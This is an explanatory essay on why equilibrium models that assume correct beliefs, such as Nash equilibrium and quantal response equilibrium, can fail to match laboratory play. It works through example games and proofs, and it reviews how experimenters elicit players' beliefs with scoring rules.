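# Why equilibrium models with correct beliefs can fail to explain how people play games, and what changes when beliefs may be wrong

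## What do equilibrium models assume about players' beliefs?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Firms setting prices and bidders in an auction are playing games in this sense. A player's best choice usually depends on what they expect the others to do, so a theory of choices also needs an account of expectations. Most of the theory that economists use assumes that players correctly expect what the others will do. When all players choose what is best for them given these correct expectations, the result is called an equilibrium.

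Economists have tested equilibrium predictions in laboratories for decades, paying participants according to how well they do. In some games people choose much as predicted, but in many others they depart from the predictions in ways that *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) describes as systematic. A prediction can fail because people respond badly to their own expectations, or because they respond sensibly to expectations that are wrong. To separate these two explanations, we have to see where each enters the theory.

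### A small game

Jack Ochs published an experiment in 1995 that included the following game. The players, Row and Column, choose a row and a column at the same time. Each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the two choices to match and gains most from a match on Heads. Column wants a mismatch. Either player can make a mixed choice, such as choosing Heads with probability one half and Tails with probability one half. The choice frequency, written σ, is how often players actually choose each option. A player's belief, written ω, is the set of probabilities they assign to the other player's options.

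Suppose Row believes that Column will play Heads with probability ω. The expected payoff of an option, written π, is its average payoff weighted by that belief, which is 4ω for Heads and 1 − ω for Tails. If Row thinks Column is tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is 2 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails, so Heads is the best reply, the option with the highest expected payoff. Heads is the best reply when ω is above 1/5, and Tails is the best reply when ω is below 1/5. At exactly 1/5 both options have an expected payoff of 0.8, so Row has no reason to prefer either one, or any mixture of them. Column's payoffs are symmetric, so Column's switching point is 1/2. Column's best reply is Tails if Column believes Row is more likely to play Heads, and Heads if Column believes Row is more likely to play Tails.

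### Nash equilibrium is two assumptions

In a Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950, no player could do better by choosing differently, given the others' choices. Ochs's game has exactly one equilibrium. It can't be a pair of certain choices, because one player would always want to switch. Both players must therefore randomize, and a player is willing to do that only when both options have the same expected payoff. Each player's frequencies must therefore make the other indifferent, which happens only when Column plays Heads one time in five and Row plays Heads half the time.

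Nash's definition of equilibrium does not mention beliefs. Goeree and Louis point out that it is equivalent to two separate conditions: players choose best replies to their beliefs, ω, and those beliefs match the other players' actual choices, σ, so that ω = σ. The assumption that beliefs are correct is easy to miss because Nash's definition computes each player's payoffs directly from σ.

Without the assumption that beliefs are correct, best replies alone rule out none of the four cells in this game. For example, Row may play Heads, expecting Column to mix evenly, while Column also plays Heads, expecting Row to favour Tails. Both have best replied to their beliefs, but Column gets nothing. The numbers 1/2 and 1/5 follow only when we add the assumption that beliefs are correct.

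In equilibrium, Row plays Heads with probability 1/2 because that makes Column indifferent between Heads and Tails. This probability therefore depends only on Column's payoffs. Oddly, if Row's prize for matching on Heads rises from 4 to 40, Row still plays Heads half the time, while Column's frequency of Heads falls from 1/5 to 1/41.

### Rational expectations

Economists call the assumption that ω = σ belief consistency, or rational expectations. The second name got its modern meaning from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), a paper about markets, not games. Muth proposed that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". In the main example, producers must start making a good one period before they sell it, and nobody can store it, so output depends on the price they expect. If an economist's model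 forecast that price better than the producers did, somebody could profit, for instance by selling forecasts. This opportunity disappears only when the producers' combined expectation equals the model's prediction.

Muth did not assume that entrepreneurs' scratch work resembles the economist's equations, that their predictions are perfect, or that they agree with one another. Errors by individual firms have little effect on the market as long as they are not all in the same direction.

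Game theory adopted a stricter version, in which each player's own belief must equal the true frequencies, so players' errors cannot cancel out. Muth's profit argument also does not carry over easily, because nobody sells forecasts to two strangers playing Heads and Tails in a laboratory. Game theorists have therefore needed other grounds for expecting correct beliefs, and they have mostly offered two.

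### Reasoning and learning

One argument for assuming correct beliefs is that players could reason their way to equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what they would have to know. It treats a mixed choice as a description of other people's uncertainty. Row picks a definite action, and "Heads with probability 1/2" is what Column believes about it. If two players each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational (chooses best replies), and know what the other believes, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

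The proof starts with any option that Column thinks Row might choose. Column knows that Row is rational, and knows Row's payoffs and belief, so that option must be a best reply to Row's belief. The same argument applies to any option that Row thinks Column might choose. Each player therefore considers possible only options that are best replies to the other player's belief, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

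When there are three or more players, they must also share a common prior, so any differences in their probabilities come only from differences in information. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which equilibrium fails when these conditions are weakened.

This does little to justify the assumption as a description of people. The beliefs in the theorem are correct because the players already know one another's beliefs, which is a strange thing to know. Aumann and Brandenburger ask "can one know what others think?" and answer with the example of a car buyer who has seen the dealer's statistics on how customers bargain, though they say they do not want to make too much of it. Their two-player result also puts the beliefs in equilibrium without tying them to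 what people do. In Ochs's game, Row could believe that Column plays Heads one time in five, be indifferent between Heads and Tails, and play Heads every time, while Column still believes that Row plays each half the time.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, say the 1995 conditions "go far beyond" the players' own rationality. For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, they assume much less, namely that each player is rational and that both understand that a plausible option stays plausible after implausible ones are removed. In almost all such games, these assumptions determine which options players use in equilibrium. They don't determine how often players use each option, so they don't show that anyone's beliefs about those frequencies are correct.

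The other reason to assume correct beliefs is that players may learn them, which does not require insight into anyone's mind. Mailath (1998) describes the evolutionary version, in which a large population of naive players plays a game repeatedly. They do not consider that their own behaviour may change how others play later, or that others are adjusting too. Successful behaviour spreads because markets weed out the unsuccessful and because people copy what works. If the process settles, beliefs should then be correct, since a player who was still being surprised would still have something to learn. Experiments have to test whether real players reach that point, and the argument gives no reason to expect correct beliefs from someone playing for the first time.

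### Allowing for mistakes

When Nash equilibrium predicts that everyone picks one particular option, a single participant who picks another refutes it. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced best replies with choices based on relative expected payoffs, with some error. In their model, each player assumes that the others choose this way too.

Psychologists studied error-prone choice before it was applied to games. They asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, and found that answers tracked the true difference but became haphazard when the difference was small. A quantal response function applies the same idea to payoffs by turning expected payoffs into choice probabilities, so that players make mistakes less often when the mistakes bring larger losses in expected payoff. A quantal response equilibrium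 (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds to expected payoffs through such a function and holds correct beliefs.

The usual choice of function is the logit. The probability of choosing option k is

σ(k) = exp(λπ(k)) / Σ exp(λπ(j)),

where the sum runs over all the player's options j. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 payoffs have no effect and every option is equally likely. As λ grows the player picks the better option more and more reliably, and in the limit always gives a best reply. One can derive the formula by adding a random disturbance to the payoff of each option and letting the player pick whichever total is larger; disturbances of one particular bell-like shape produce the logit exactly.

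QRE doesn't have to use the logit, though. In a regular QRE, the response function only has to be continuous, give every option some probability, make an option more likely when its payoff rises and the others stay the same, and give options with higher expected payoffs higher probabilities. The last condition is called monotonicity. Some such restriction is needed because QRE with no limits on the disturbances can reproduce any behaviour, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007).

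### One equilibrium worked through

Goeree and Louis use this game to show where correct beliefs enter:

| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: D** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

D is better for Row whatever Column does, and R is better for Column whatever Row does. The only Nash equilibrium is D and R, and unlike in Ochs's game, the players reach it with any beliefs.

Let Row believe that Column plays L with probability ω₁. Then U is worth 2 − ω₁ and D is worth 3 + ω₁, so D is ahead by 1 + 2ω₁. Let Column believe that Row plays U with probability ω₂. Then L is worth 5 + ω₂, R is worth 8 − ω₂, and R is ahead by 3 − 2ω₂. With q for the chance that Row plays U and p for the chance that Column plays L, the logit rule gives

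q = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + 2ω₁))) and p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(3 − 2ω₂))).

So far these are only two noisy responses to two arbitrary beliefs. At λ = 1, as the beliefs range from 0 to 1, q can be anything from 0.047 to 0.269, and so can p. QRE adds ω₁ = p and ω₂ = q:

q = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + 2p))) and p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(3 − 2q))).

The same two probabilities now appear on both sides of the equations, as what players do on the left and what they expect each other to do on the right. The correct-beliefs assumption consists entirely of this substitution, which reduces the possible outcomes from a square to a single point.

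We can't solve for p and q algebraically, but in this game we can find them by repeatedly correcting a guess. We first assume Row believes that L and R are equally likely, then calculate Row's response and Column's response to that. We then repeat the calculation with Column's response as Row's new belief.

| Round | Row's belief that Column plays L | Row's chance of U | Column's chance of L in response |
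|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.1192 | 0.0594 |
| 2 | 0.0594 | 0.2462 | 0.0753 |
| 3 | 0.0753 | 0.2404 | 0.0745 |
| 4 | 0.0745 | 0.2407 | 0.0746 |

The solution is about q = 0.241 and p = 0.075. Row makes the lower-payoff choice, U, about one time in four. Column, who would lose more by a mistake, makes one about one time in thirteen. If Row believed that Column never made mistakes, Row would play U with probability 0.269. Correctly forecasting Column's mistakes makes U slightly less attractive to Row and lowers that probability to 0.241.

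Guess-and-correct works here because each round removes about 95% of the remaining error, but it is not a safe general method. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, tells readers not to use it and recommends following the solutions step by step as λ rises from zero.

### What QRE explains

In Ochs's game, Nash equilibrium has Row playing Heads half the time no matter how large the prize for matching on Heads. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to Ochs's data in blocks of rounds. Turocy repeated the exercise and reproduced their estimates of λ but not their measure of how well the model fitted, and could not explain the discrepancy.

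| Rounds | Row plays Heads: observed | QRE | Column plays Heads: observed | QRE | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | practically infinite |

The Nash prediction is 0.5 for Row and 0.2 for Column throughout. For 48 rounds both players chose Heads more often than that, and in rounds 33 to 48 QRE matches the data almost exactly. Column played Heads about 30% of the time, so Row's expected payoff was about 1.2 from Heads and 0.7 from Tails, and a Row player who tends to choose better options will play Heads more than half the time. In the last four rounds, Row played Heads less than half the time although it still had the higher expected payoff. No logit QRE of this game allows that, and the estimate of λ went to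 infinity. Four rounds are not much data, but some games reliably produce such patterns.

A test on prices is harder to pass, because the researchers did not fit λ to the data. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe an experiment by Capra and colleagues in which two sellers each named a price between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sold one unit, and the higher-priced seller had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. Prices averaged about 69 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8. Logit QRE, with a λ taken from an earlier experiment on a different game, gives averages of 78 and 128.

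That result depends on correct beliefs as well as noise. Noise alone would only scatter prices somewhat above 60. But a seller who knows that others price too high loses little by pricing high too, and others know this in turn, so the small errors build on one another until the average price is far from the Nash price.

### Careless players, perfect forecasts

Goeree and Louis quote an unnamed behavioural economist's joke about quantal response equilibrium (QRE): "I like the Q and the R but not the E." In the worked game, Row cannot reliably pick D over U, although D pays more in both columns. Yet QRE assumes Row knows that Column will make a mistake 7.5% of the time, a number that comes from equations that can only be solved numerically. Even if Row and Column differ in precision, each must hold exactly the right belief about the other. In this game, QRE requires more accurate beliefs than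 Nash equilibrium, which holds whatever the players believe. The slightest error in Row's forecast changes Row's choice probabilities, so play is no longer a QRE.

The noise in QRE need not represent mistakes. It may reflect real features of a player's situation that the researcher cannot see, such as a passing taste for one option. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that QRE is equivalent to the equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoffs are perturbed in this way. This answers the part of the complaint that treats the noise as carelessness, but players must still correctly predict how often everyone else will choose each option.

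The main defence of assuming correct beliefs is the one Muth gave for markets, that the equations describe where play settles, not how players reason. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey define equilibrium this way, as a state with "no opportunity for learning" because choices already match beliefs. On this view, Row has not solved the equations but has played many Columns and seen L about one time in thirteen.

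That is a reasonable defence, but it requires assumptions that are not in QRE's equations. Play must be able to settle at the equilibrium, and Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, found that when players repeatedly respond to the previous round by the logit rule, some QREs are unstable, so play does not end up there. Players also need experience. Ochs's participants fit this pattern for a while, with the match for Row worst in the first sixteen rounds and best in the third block. Someone who plays a game once, without feedback, has had no chance to learn how often others make mistakes, so the defence gives no reason to expect that person's beliefs to be correct.

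## When do correct beliefs rule out the choices people make?

Correct beliefs are easiest to defend when players have had time to learn. In most of the games in *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), participants played fifteen rounds against changing opponents and saw the opponent's choice after each round. Some of the results match a QRE almost perfectly. In other games no regular QRE comes close, whatever response function we pick, and a few lines of algebra show why.

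Each game below has three options, R, B and Y, and is symmetric, so both players face the same payoff table. Let r, b and y be the frequencies with which people choose each option. Because everyone is in the same position, these frequencies describe both a player's own choices and those of the opponent.

### Comparing two rankings

In a regular QRE, people choose better-paying options more often. If their beliefs are also correct, the payoffs that guide them come from the same frequencies that their choices produce. One can therefore test the model by computing each option's expected payoff against the observed frequencies and checking whether the options rank the same by payoff as by frequency. Goeree and Louis proved that, borderline cases aside, some regular QRE produces exactly the observed frequencies if the two rankings agree, and none does if they disagree.

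Here is a game that passes, which Goeree and García-Pola call g1. The first three columns of numbers are the chooser's payoffs in tokens.

| Own choice | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y | Chosen | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 120 | 10 | 7% | 88.1 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 240 | 71% | 124.5 |
| Y | 10 | 110 | 120 | 22% | 105.2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play R, but only 7% of choices were R. QRE does much better. B has the highest payoff against the observed choices, followed by Y and then R, and people chose B most often and R least often. The predicted frequencies also match the observed ones. Goeree and García-Pola estimate λ at 0.063 for this game, and applying the logit rule with that λ to the payoffs in the last column gives 7% R, 72% B and 21% Y.

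The players' beliefs were incorrect. On average, they said they expected 13% R, 53% B and 34% Y. Given that belief, R, B and Y are worth 68.3, 135.9 and 100.4 tokens, which is the same order as under correct beliefs but with wider gaps. With λ at 0.034, the logit rule then predicts 7% R, 71% B and 21% Y. A good QRE fit is therefore weak evidence about beliefs, because the choices in g1 fit inaccurate forecasts as well as accurate ones if λ is about half as large.

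### A game where no regular QRE fits

The game g2 looks just as harmless.

| Own choice | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y | Chosen | Average stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

Suppose that people choose B most often, that everyone correctly expects this, and that better-paying options are always the more popular ones.

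1. Compare Y with R. Y pays 20 less when the other player picks R, 20 more when they pick B and 30 more when they pick Y, so its lead is 20(b − r) + 30y. B is more common than R, so the lead is positive.
2. Y pays more than R, so people choose Y more often than R.
3. Now compare Y with B. They pay the same against B. Y pays 20 less against R and 20 more against Y, so its lead is 20(y − r). We have just found that Y is more common than R, so this lead is positive too.
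4. Y pays more than B, so people choose Y more often than B. But we started by supposing that B was the most common choice.

The supposition contradicts itself, so no regular QRE of g2 has B as the most common choice.

We can drop the supposition because B pays at least as much as R against every choice, and strictly more against B and Y, so people choose B more often than R in any regular QRE. Steps 1 to 4 need no other assumption, so in every regular QRE of the game people choose Y most often, then B, then R. B's share is therefore always below one half, compared with the observed 88%. In logit QRE, B's share rises from a third at λ = 0 to a peak of about 36%, then falls as play moves towards everyone choosing Y.

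### Correct beliefs and costly mistakes

Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium of g2. If all the others play B, then B and Y both pay 100 and R pays 80, so nobody gains by switching. Players who have correct beliefs and choose without error could therefore all keep playing B.

Correct beliefs rule out a population that mostly plays B when players make mistakes, make the mistakes with smaller losses more often, and know this about one another. In such a population, a player who mistakenly chooses Y instead of B loses nothing, while one who chooses R loses 20 tokens, so mistaken choices of Y should be more common. That small imbalance is enough to make Y better than B, and once everyone knows it, they leave B. The conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers in g2, since Goeree and Louis analyse another game with this structure, in which everyone playing B is also a Nash equilibrium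 that no regular QRE can reach.

Goeree and García-Pola conclude that to explain the B choices, the assumption of rational expectations "has to be relaxed". That follows only if we assume that mistakes that lose more are rarer. Reinhard Selten's 1975 theory of mistakes doesn't assume this. His players "tremble", which means that every option has some small chance of being played, however much it loses. If the g2 players aimed at B and trembled onto R and Y equally often, then r = y, the lead 20(y − r) is zero, and B is a best reply to correct beliefs. The observed shares of R and Y, 6% each, fit this pattern. Goeree and García-Pola fit a one-parameter version of this model, and on g2 it narrowly fails their statistical test, while logit QRE misses the same threshold by a factor of more than twenty.

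I don't find trembles a satisfying explanation, since B and Y then have equal payoffs and the model gives no reason to aim for B. But because trembles are possible, g2 refutes only the combination of two assumptions: that beliefs are correct, and that mistakes are less likely when they lose more payoff. The proof alone doesn't show which one to give up.

### Can the players' tastes rescue QRE?

The proof also assumes that players care about expected tokens. It still holds under some changes to this assumption but fails under others.

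Averaging over people who differ can mislead. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested QRE on a series of matching-pennies games without assuming a particular distribution of noise. With two options, their test checks that people don't choose an option less often when its expected advantage grows from one game to the next. They rejected QRE when they pooled everyone's choices, but could not reject it for over half of the participants taken one at a time. Pooling can't explain the failure in g2, however. If beliefs are correct, all players see the same expected payoffs, so each of them, careful or careless, picks Y more often than B and B more often than R. Averaging over such players, or over rounds, preserves that order.

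Risk aversion doesn't help either. Replace each payoff x by its utility u(x). Y's lead over R becomes

(b − r)[u(100) − u(80)] + y[u(40) − u(10)],

which is positive for anyone who prefers more tokens to fewer, as long as B is more common than R. Y's lead over B becomes

y[u(40) − u(20)] − r[u(100) − u(80)].

A risk-averse person has concave utility, so 20 extra tokens are worth at least as much to them when they have 20 as when they have 80. Since y is greater than r, the lead is positive and the proof holds, even if every player has a different degree of risk aversion.

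If players are risk-seeking, some regular QRE could have B as the most common choice. For example, if utility is the square of the payoff, adding 20 tokens to 80 raises utility three times as much as adding 20 to 20, so B has a higher expected utility than Y whenever Y is less than three times as common as R. The logit rule would still fail because, given the observed choices, B's expected utility would exceed Y's by only about a twentieth as much as Y's exceeds R's. Any λ large enough to make B fifteen times as common as Y would reduce R's predicted share to practically zero.

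Concern for the other player is a more serious rival explanation. Against the observed choices, B and Y both earn the chooser 95.2 tokens, but the opponent averages 98.8 tokens against B and 20.6 against Y. A player with correct beliefs who cares even slightly about the opponent's earnings will therefore prefer B to Y. If players value the opponent's tokens at about 23% of their own, R and Y become equally attractive, B is worth 18 tokens more than either, and a logit QRE with λ near 0.15 reproduces the g2 choices exactly.

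That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because it uses two adjustable numbers to match two independent frequencies. We can also test the 23% weight in g1, where people played for the same kind of tokens. In g1, Y gives the opponent about 94 tokens more than B does. A weight of 23% would put Y ahead of B, but people chose B three times as often as Y. So altruism strong enough to explain g2 predicts the wrong favourite in g1. With a smaller weight, the proof in g2 would still fail, but the logit rule would no longer match the frequencies.

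### How far wrong beliefs help

In g2, players said they expected R a quarter of the time on average, but people chose it 6% of the time.

| Option | Expected payoff, average stated belief | Expected payoff, actual choices | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 68.9 | 77.0 | 6% |
| B | 81.6 | 95.2 | 88% |
| Y | 81.2 | 95.2 | 6% |

Under the average stated belief, R is slightly more common than Y, so B is slightly better than Y. Step 2 of the proof no longer imposes a constraint, because beliefs about how often people choose Y and R need not match how often they actually do. The contradiction therefore disappears, and it becomes possible for people to choose mostly B.

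B's popularity over Y is possible but hardly explained, because B's lead is only 0.4 tokens. Participants earned one Australian dollar for every 150 tokens, so this is about a quarter of a cent. With a lead that small, the logit rule needs a λ of about 6.7 to make B fifteen times as common as Y, roughly a hundred times the value that fits g1. A player that precise would practically never choose R, which is 12 tokens behind Y under the average belief, but people chose R as often as Y.

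The averages might hide individuals whose choices fit their own beliefs, so we can check whether each choice was a best reply to that person's stated belief. In g2, 54% of choices were best replies and 41% were second-best. B is never the worst option, and only 12% of choices were something other than B, so at least a third of all choices were B made by someone whose stated belief gave Y an expected payoff at least as high as B's. Either the stated beliefs are poor measurements of what these people expected, or something besides expected payoff led them to choose B.

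A belief that participants did not report would explain their choices. Someone who expects half R, half B and no Y values the options at 90, 100 and 90 tokens, and the logit rule with a λ of about 0.27 then gives choice probabilities of 6%, 88% and 6%.

### A game that allows only equal thirds

In g2, correct beliefs force the wrong ranking. In the game g3 they don't allow any ranking at all.

| Own choice | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y | Chosen | Average stated belief |
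|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 20 | 100 | 14% | 21% |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 38% | 34% |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 100 | 48% | 46% |

B's payoff is 20(b − y) higher than R's, Y's is 20(y − r) higher than B's, and Y's is 20(b − r) higher than R's.

If people choose B more often than R, then B must pay more than R, which requires b > y. But b > r also means that Y pays more than R, so people choose Y more often than R. Y then pays more than B, so y > b, which is a contradiction. Assuming r > b leads to the mirror-image contradiction, so b = r. B and R must then pay the same, which means b = y as well. In the only regular QRE, everyone chooses each option a third of the time.

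When players choose each option a third of the time, all three options pay 53.3 tokens on average, so logit QRE predicts equal thirds at every level of precision λ. Even a player who calculates perfectly should choose each option with equal probability. Similarly, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that when the stakes in ordinary matching pennies are symmetric, every regular QRE has both players mixing evenly. In that game, the even mix is also the only Nash equilibrium. But g3 also has Nash equilibria in which everyone plays R, everyone plays B or everyone plays Y, and none of these is close to a regular QRE.

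In g3, participants chose Y nearly half the time. Given their average stated belief, Y is worth 63.8 tokens, R 61.2 and B 58.8, which explains why Y was the most popular choice. These values don't explain why participants chose B almost three times as often as R, even though R is worth more. Using the true frequencies instead of the stated belief doesn't change how the three options rank by value.

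Average beliefs are a less reliable guide in g3 than in g2. The best reply in g3 depends only on which option you think the other player is least likely to choose. It is Y if that option is R, R if it is B, and B if it is Y. A minority who expected few Ys would have had good reason to pick B, but their beliefs would not show up in the average. Differences in beliefs could therefore, in principle, produce the observed ranking.

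### Two options that pay the same

In g7, another game from the same experiment, participants chose R 65% of the time, B 29% and Y 6%. Beliefs cannot explain why they chose R more often than B. The two options are clones, meaning they pay the chooser the same amount whatever the other player does, so their expected payoffs are equal under every possible belief, right or wrong.

A regular QRE requires people to choose clones equally often. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey derive this from continuity and monotonicity. Suppose people favoured R at equal payoffs. By continuity, they would still favour R if its payoff were slightly lower, which would violate monotonicity because R would then pay less. Allowing beliefs to be wrong doesn't relax this requirement, so the failure in g7 comes from the rule that turns payoffs into choices, or from the assumption that players care only about their own tokens.

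This lets us sort failures by whether any belief would rank the options by payoff in the order people chose them. Some belief would do so in g2 and g3, even if it isn't the average one people reported, but no belief would in g7.

Requiring an even split between clones can also make predictions about other options wrong. Goeree and Louis describe a game in which R and B both pay 3, 2 and 1 against R, B and Y, while Y pays 2, 3 and 4. If players choose these options with frequencies r, b and y, Y pays b − r + 3y more than either clone. If they must choose the clones equally often, b − r is zero and Y is the best option, so Y is the most common choice in every regular QRE. But at the frequencies from g7, the clones would pay 0.18 more than Y. Y is also the most common choice in every QRE of g7, yet only 6% of choices there were Y. Correct beliefs are compatible with what people did in g7 if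 players can split their choices between tied options however they like, which Nash equilibrium allows and regular QRE does not.

A player might prefer one clone to the other because they give the opponent different payoffs. In Goeree and Louis's game, an opponent who plays R gets 3 if you choose R and 2 if you choose B, so a considerate player isn't indifferent. The clones in g7 must also give the opponent different payoffs. Otherwise, splitting play evenly between them would leave all expected payoffs unchanged, and there would be a regular QRE in which Y is rare.

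One option may also stand out, for instance because of its place in the table. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) divides each player's options into focal and non-focal ones and adds a bonus to the expected payoffs of the focal ones in the choice rule. For g7 the bonus would have to make R about 2.2 times as likely as B. Beliefs stay correct in this model, so players anticipate one another's attraction to the focal option.

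The noise may also differ between options. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, in which the payoff disturbance has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. People would then choose the worst and the best about half the time each and the middle one almost never. In 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence that people choose worse options more often than better ones. The g7 result is some evidence against the even split, but it comes from only 120 choices by eight people, and one or two participants who favored R could have produced much of the gap.

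The logit rule treats each copy of an option as a separate alternative. At λ = 0, a player with one outside option and two other choices takes the outside option a third of the time, and adding an identical outside option raises the total share for the two copies to half. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) uses a coordination game to show that duplicating one player's outside option changes the logit equilibrium, even though the copy adds no new payoffs for either player.

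In a neighbouring game, g8, the options R and Y are almost clones. R never pays more than Y and sometimes pays slightly less, yet people chose Y 76% of the time and R 18%. Logit QRE can't explain this, because it predicts nearly equal shares when payoffs are nearly equal. Other regular response functions can, because monotonicity requires only that the better option be more popular, by any amount. So g8 is evidence against the logit formula, but it is consistent with both correct beliefs and monotonicity.

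## What do players say they expect, and do they act on it?

In g2, people chose B far more often than their stated beliefs justified. To tell whether they ignored their beliefs or reported them inaccurately, we need to know how researchers measure beliefs.

A player's belief may differ from what the other players do, and a player's choice may differ from the best reply to that belief. Either error can occur without the other. Someone who expects R when everybody plays B is wrong about the others but may still choose the best reply to R. Someone else may forecast the others exactly and then choose a poor reply. Nash equilibrium rules out both errors, while QRE allows poor replies but not wrong beliefs.

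### Paying people for their forecasts

Researchers usually ask each participant to state the probability that the opponent will choose each option, and pay more for better forecasts. Polonio and Coricelli (2019), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games*, used a quadratic scoring rule that pays €10 minus €5 times the sum of the squared errors. The error for each option is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the opponent chose that option and 0 otherwise.

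If a participant thinks the opponent will play B with probability 60%, Y with 30% and R with 10%, and reports this belief, the errors when the opponent plays B are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.26, so the participant earns €10 − €5 × 0.26 = €8.70. The payment is €5.70 if the opponent plays Y and €3.70 if the opponent plays R. The average payment, weighted by the participant's belief, is €7.30. Claiming to be certain of B would pay €10 if the opponent plays B and nothing otherwise, which is €6 on average. In general, a false report lowers the average payment by €5 times the sum of the squared differences between the report and the real belief, so reporting the real belief always gives the highest average payment.

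It doesn't pay best by much. Moving ten percentage points from one option to another costs the participant ten cents.

The rule also gives risk-averse people a reason to report beliefs closer to equal thirds than the ones they hold, which makes them look less confident than they are. The truthful participant above could earn as little as €3.70 or as much as €8.70, while one who reports equal thirds gets €6.67 for certain.

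Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule (2013) removes this incentive. The score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. In the example, the truthful participant wins with probability 87%, 57% or 37%, depending on what the opponent does, or 73% overall. Reporting equal thirds would lower the overall chance to 67%. Because the participant either wins the prize or doesn't, risk aversion doesn't affect which report is best, and anyone who prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one should tell the truth.

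Wilson and Vespa (2018) found a way to apply this rule without showing participants a formula. The participant reports a probability q for some event, and the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the participant wins if the report is higher than at least one of the numbers. If it doesn't happen, the participant wins if the report is lower than at least one of them. The chances of winning are 1 − (1 − q)² and 1 − q², respectively, which is the quadratic rule. Goeree and García-Pola extended this method to three options for the thirteen games that include g1, g2 and g3. The prize for the belief task was 60 tokens, or 40 Australian cents, so a report that was off by ten points reduced expected earnings by well under a cent.

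### Hedging

Paying for both the game and the forecast also gives risk-averse players a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a player earns €10 for picking the same side of a coin as an opponent who is equally likely to pick either. The player picks Heads. Under the quadratic rule above, the truthful forecast of 50% pays €7.50 for certain, so the player ends up with €17.50 if the opponent picks Heads and €7.50 if the opponent picks Tails. By overstating the chance of Tails, the player can earn more from the forecast when the game pays nothing. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their earnings would report about 64% for Tails and end up with roughly €15.90 or €8.70.

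A researcher would then record that the player expected Tails and played Heads. The payment scheme alone causes the player's apparent failure to best reply to their own belief.

Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, prevents hedging. The player never receives both payments, so money from the forecast cannot make up for a loss in the game. Goeree and García-Pola made this random choice after every round. A simpler remedy is to pay little for forecasts. Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, paid for both tasks in the same game, but offered at most £2 for forecasts and £11 for choices. Blanco and colleagues found in 2010 that some participants do hedge when the opportunity is easy to see.

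### Can researchers trust the answers?

The binarized rule gives people a reason to tell the truth only if they understand it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that participants reported more accurately when the instructions told them that the truth would maximise their expected payment than when the instructions spelled out the payments. False reports leaned towards the middle of the scale. Experimenters should therefore tell participants that truthful reports are in their interest and leave out most of the arithmetic. Goeree and García-Pola's instructions told participants that stating their true beliefs would maximise their chance of winning, but participants also saw the result of the computer's draw after each round.

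Some questions about beliefs give people a reason to change the choice itself. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by "how likely is it that you were right?" Suppose a right answer pays €1 and the forecast pays up to €2 under a quadratic rule. A participant sees three answers that are equally likely to be right and a fourth that is obviously wrong. Picking one of the three and honestly reporting a one-third chance of being right earns about €1.89 on average. Picking the obviously wrong answer and reporting that it is certainly wrong earns €2. If the forecast paid at most €1, picking the wrong answer would earn less on average than picking one of the three.

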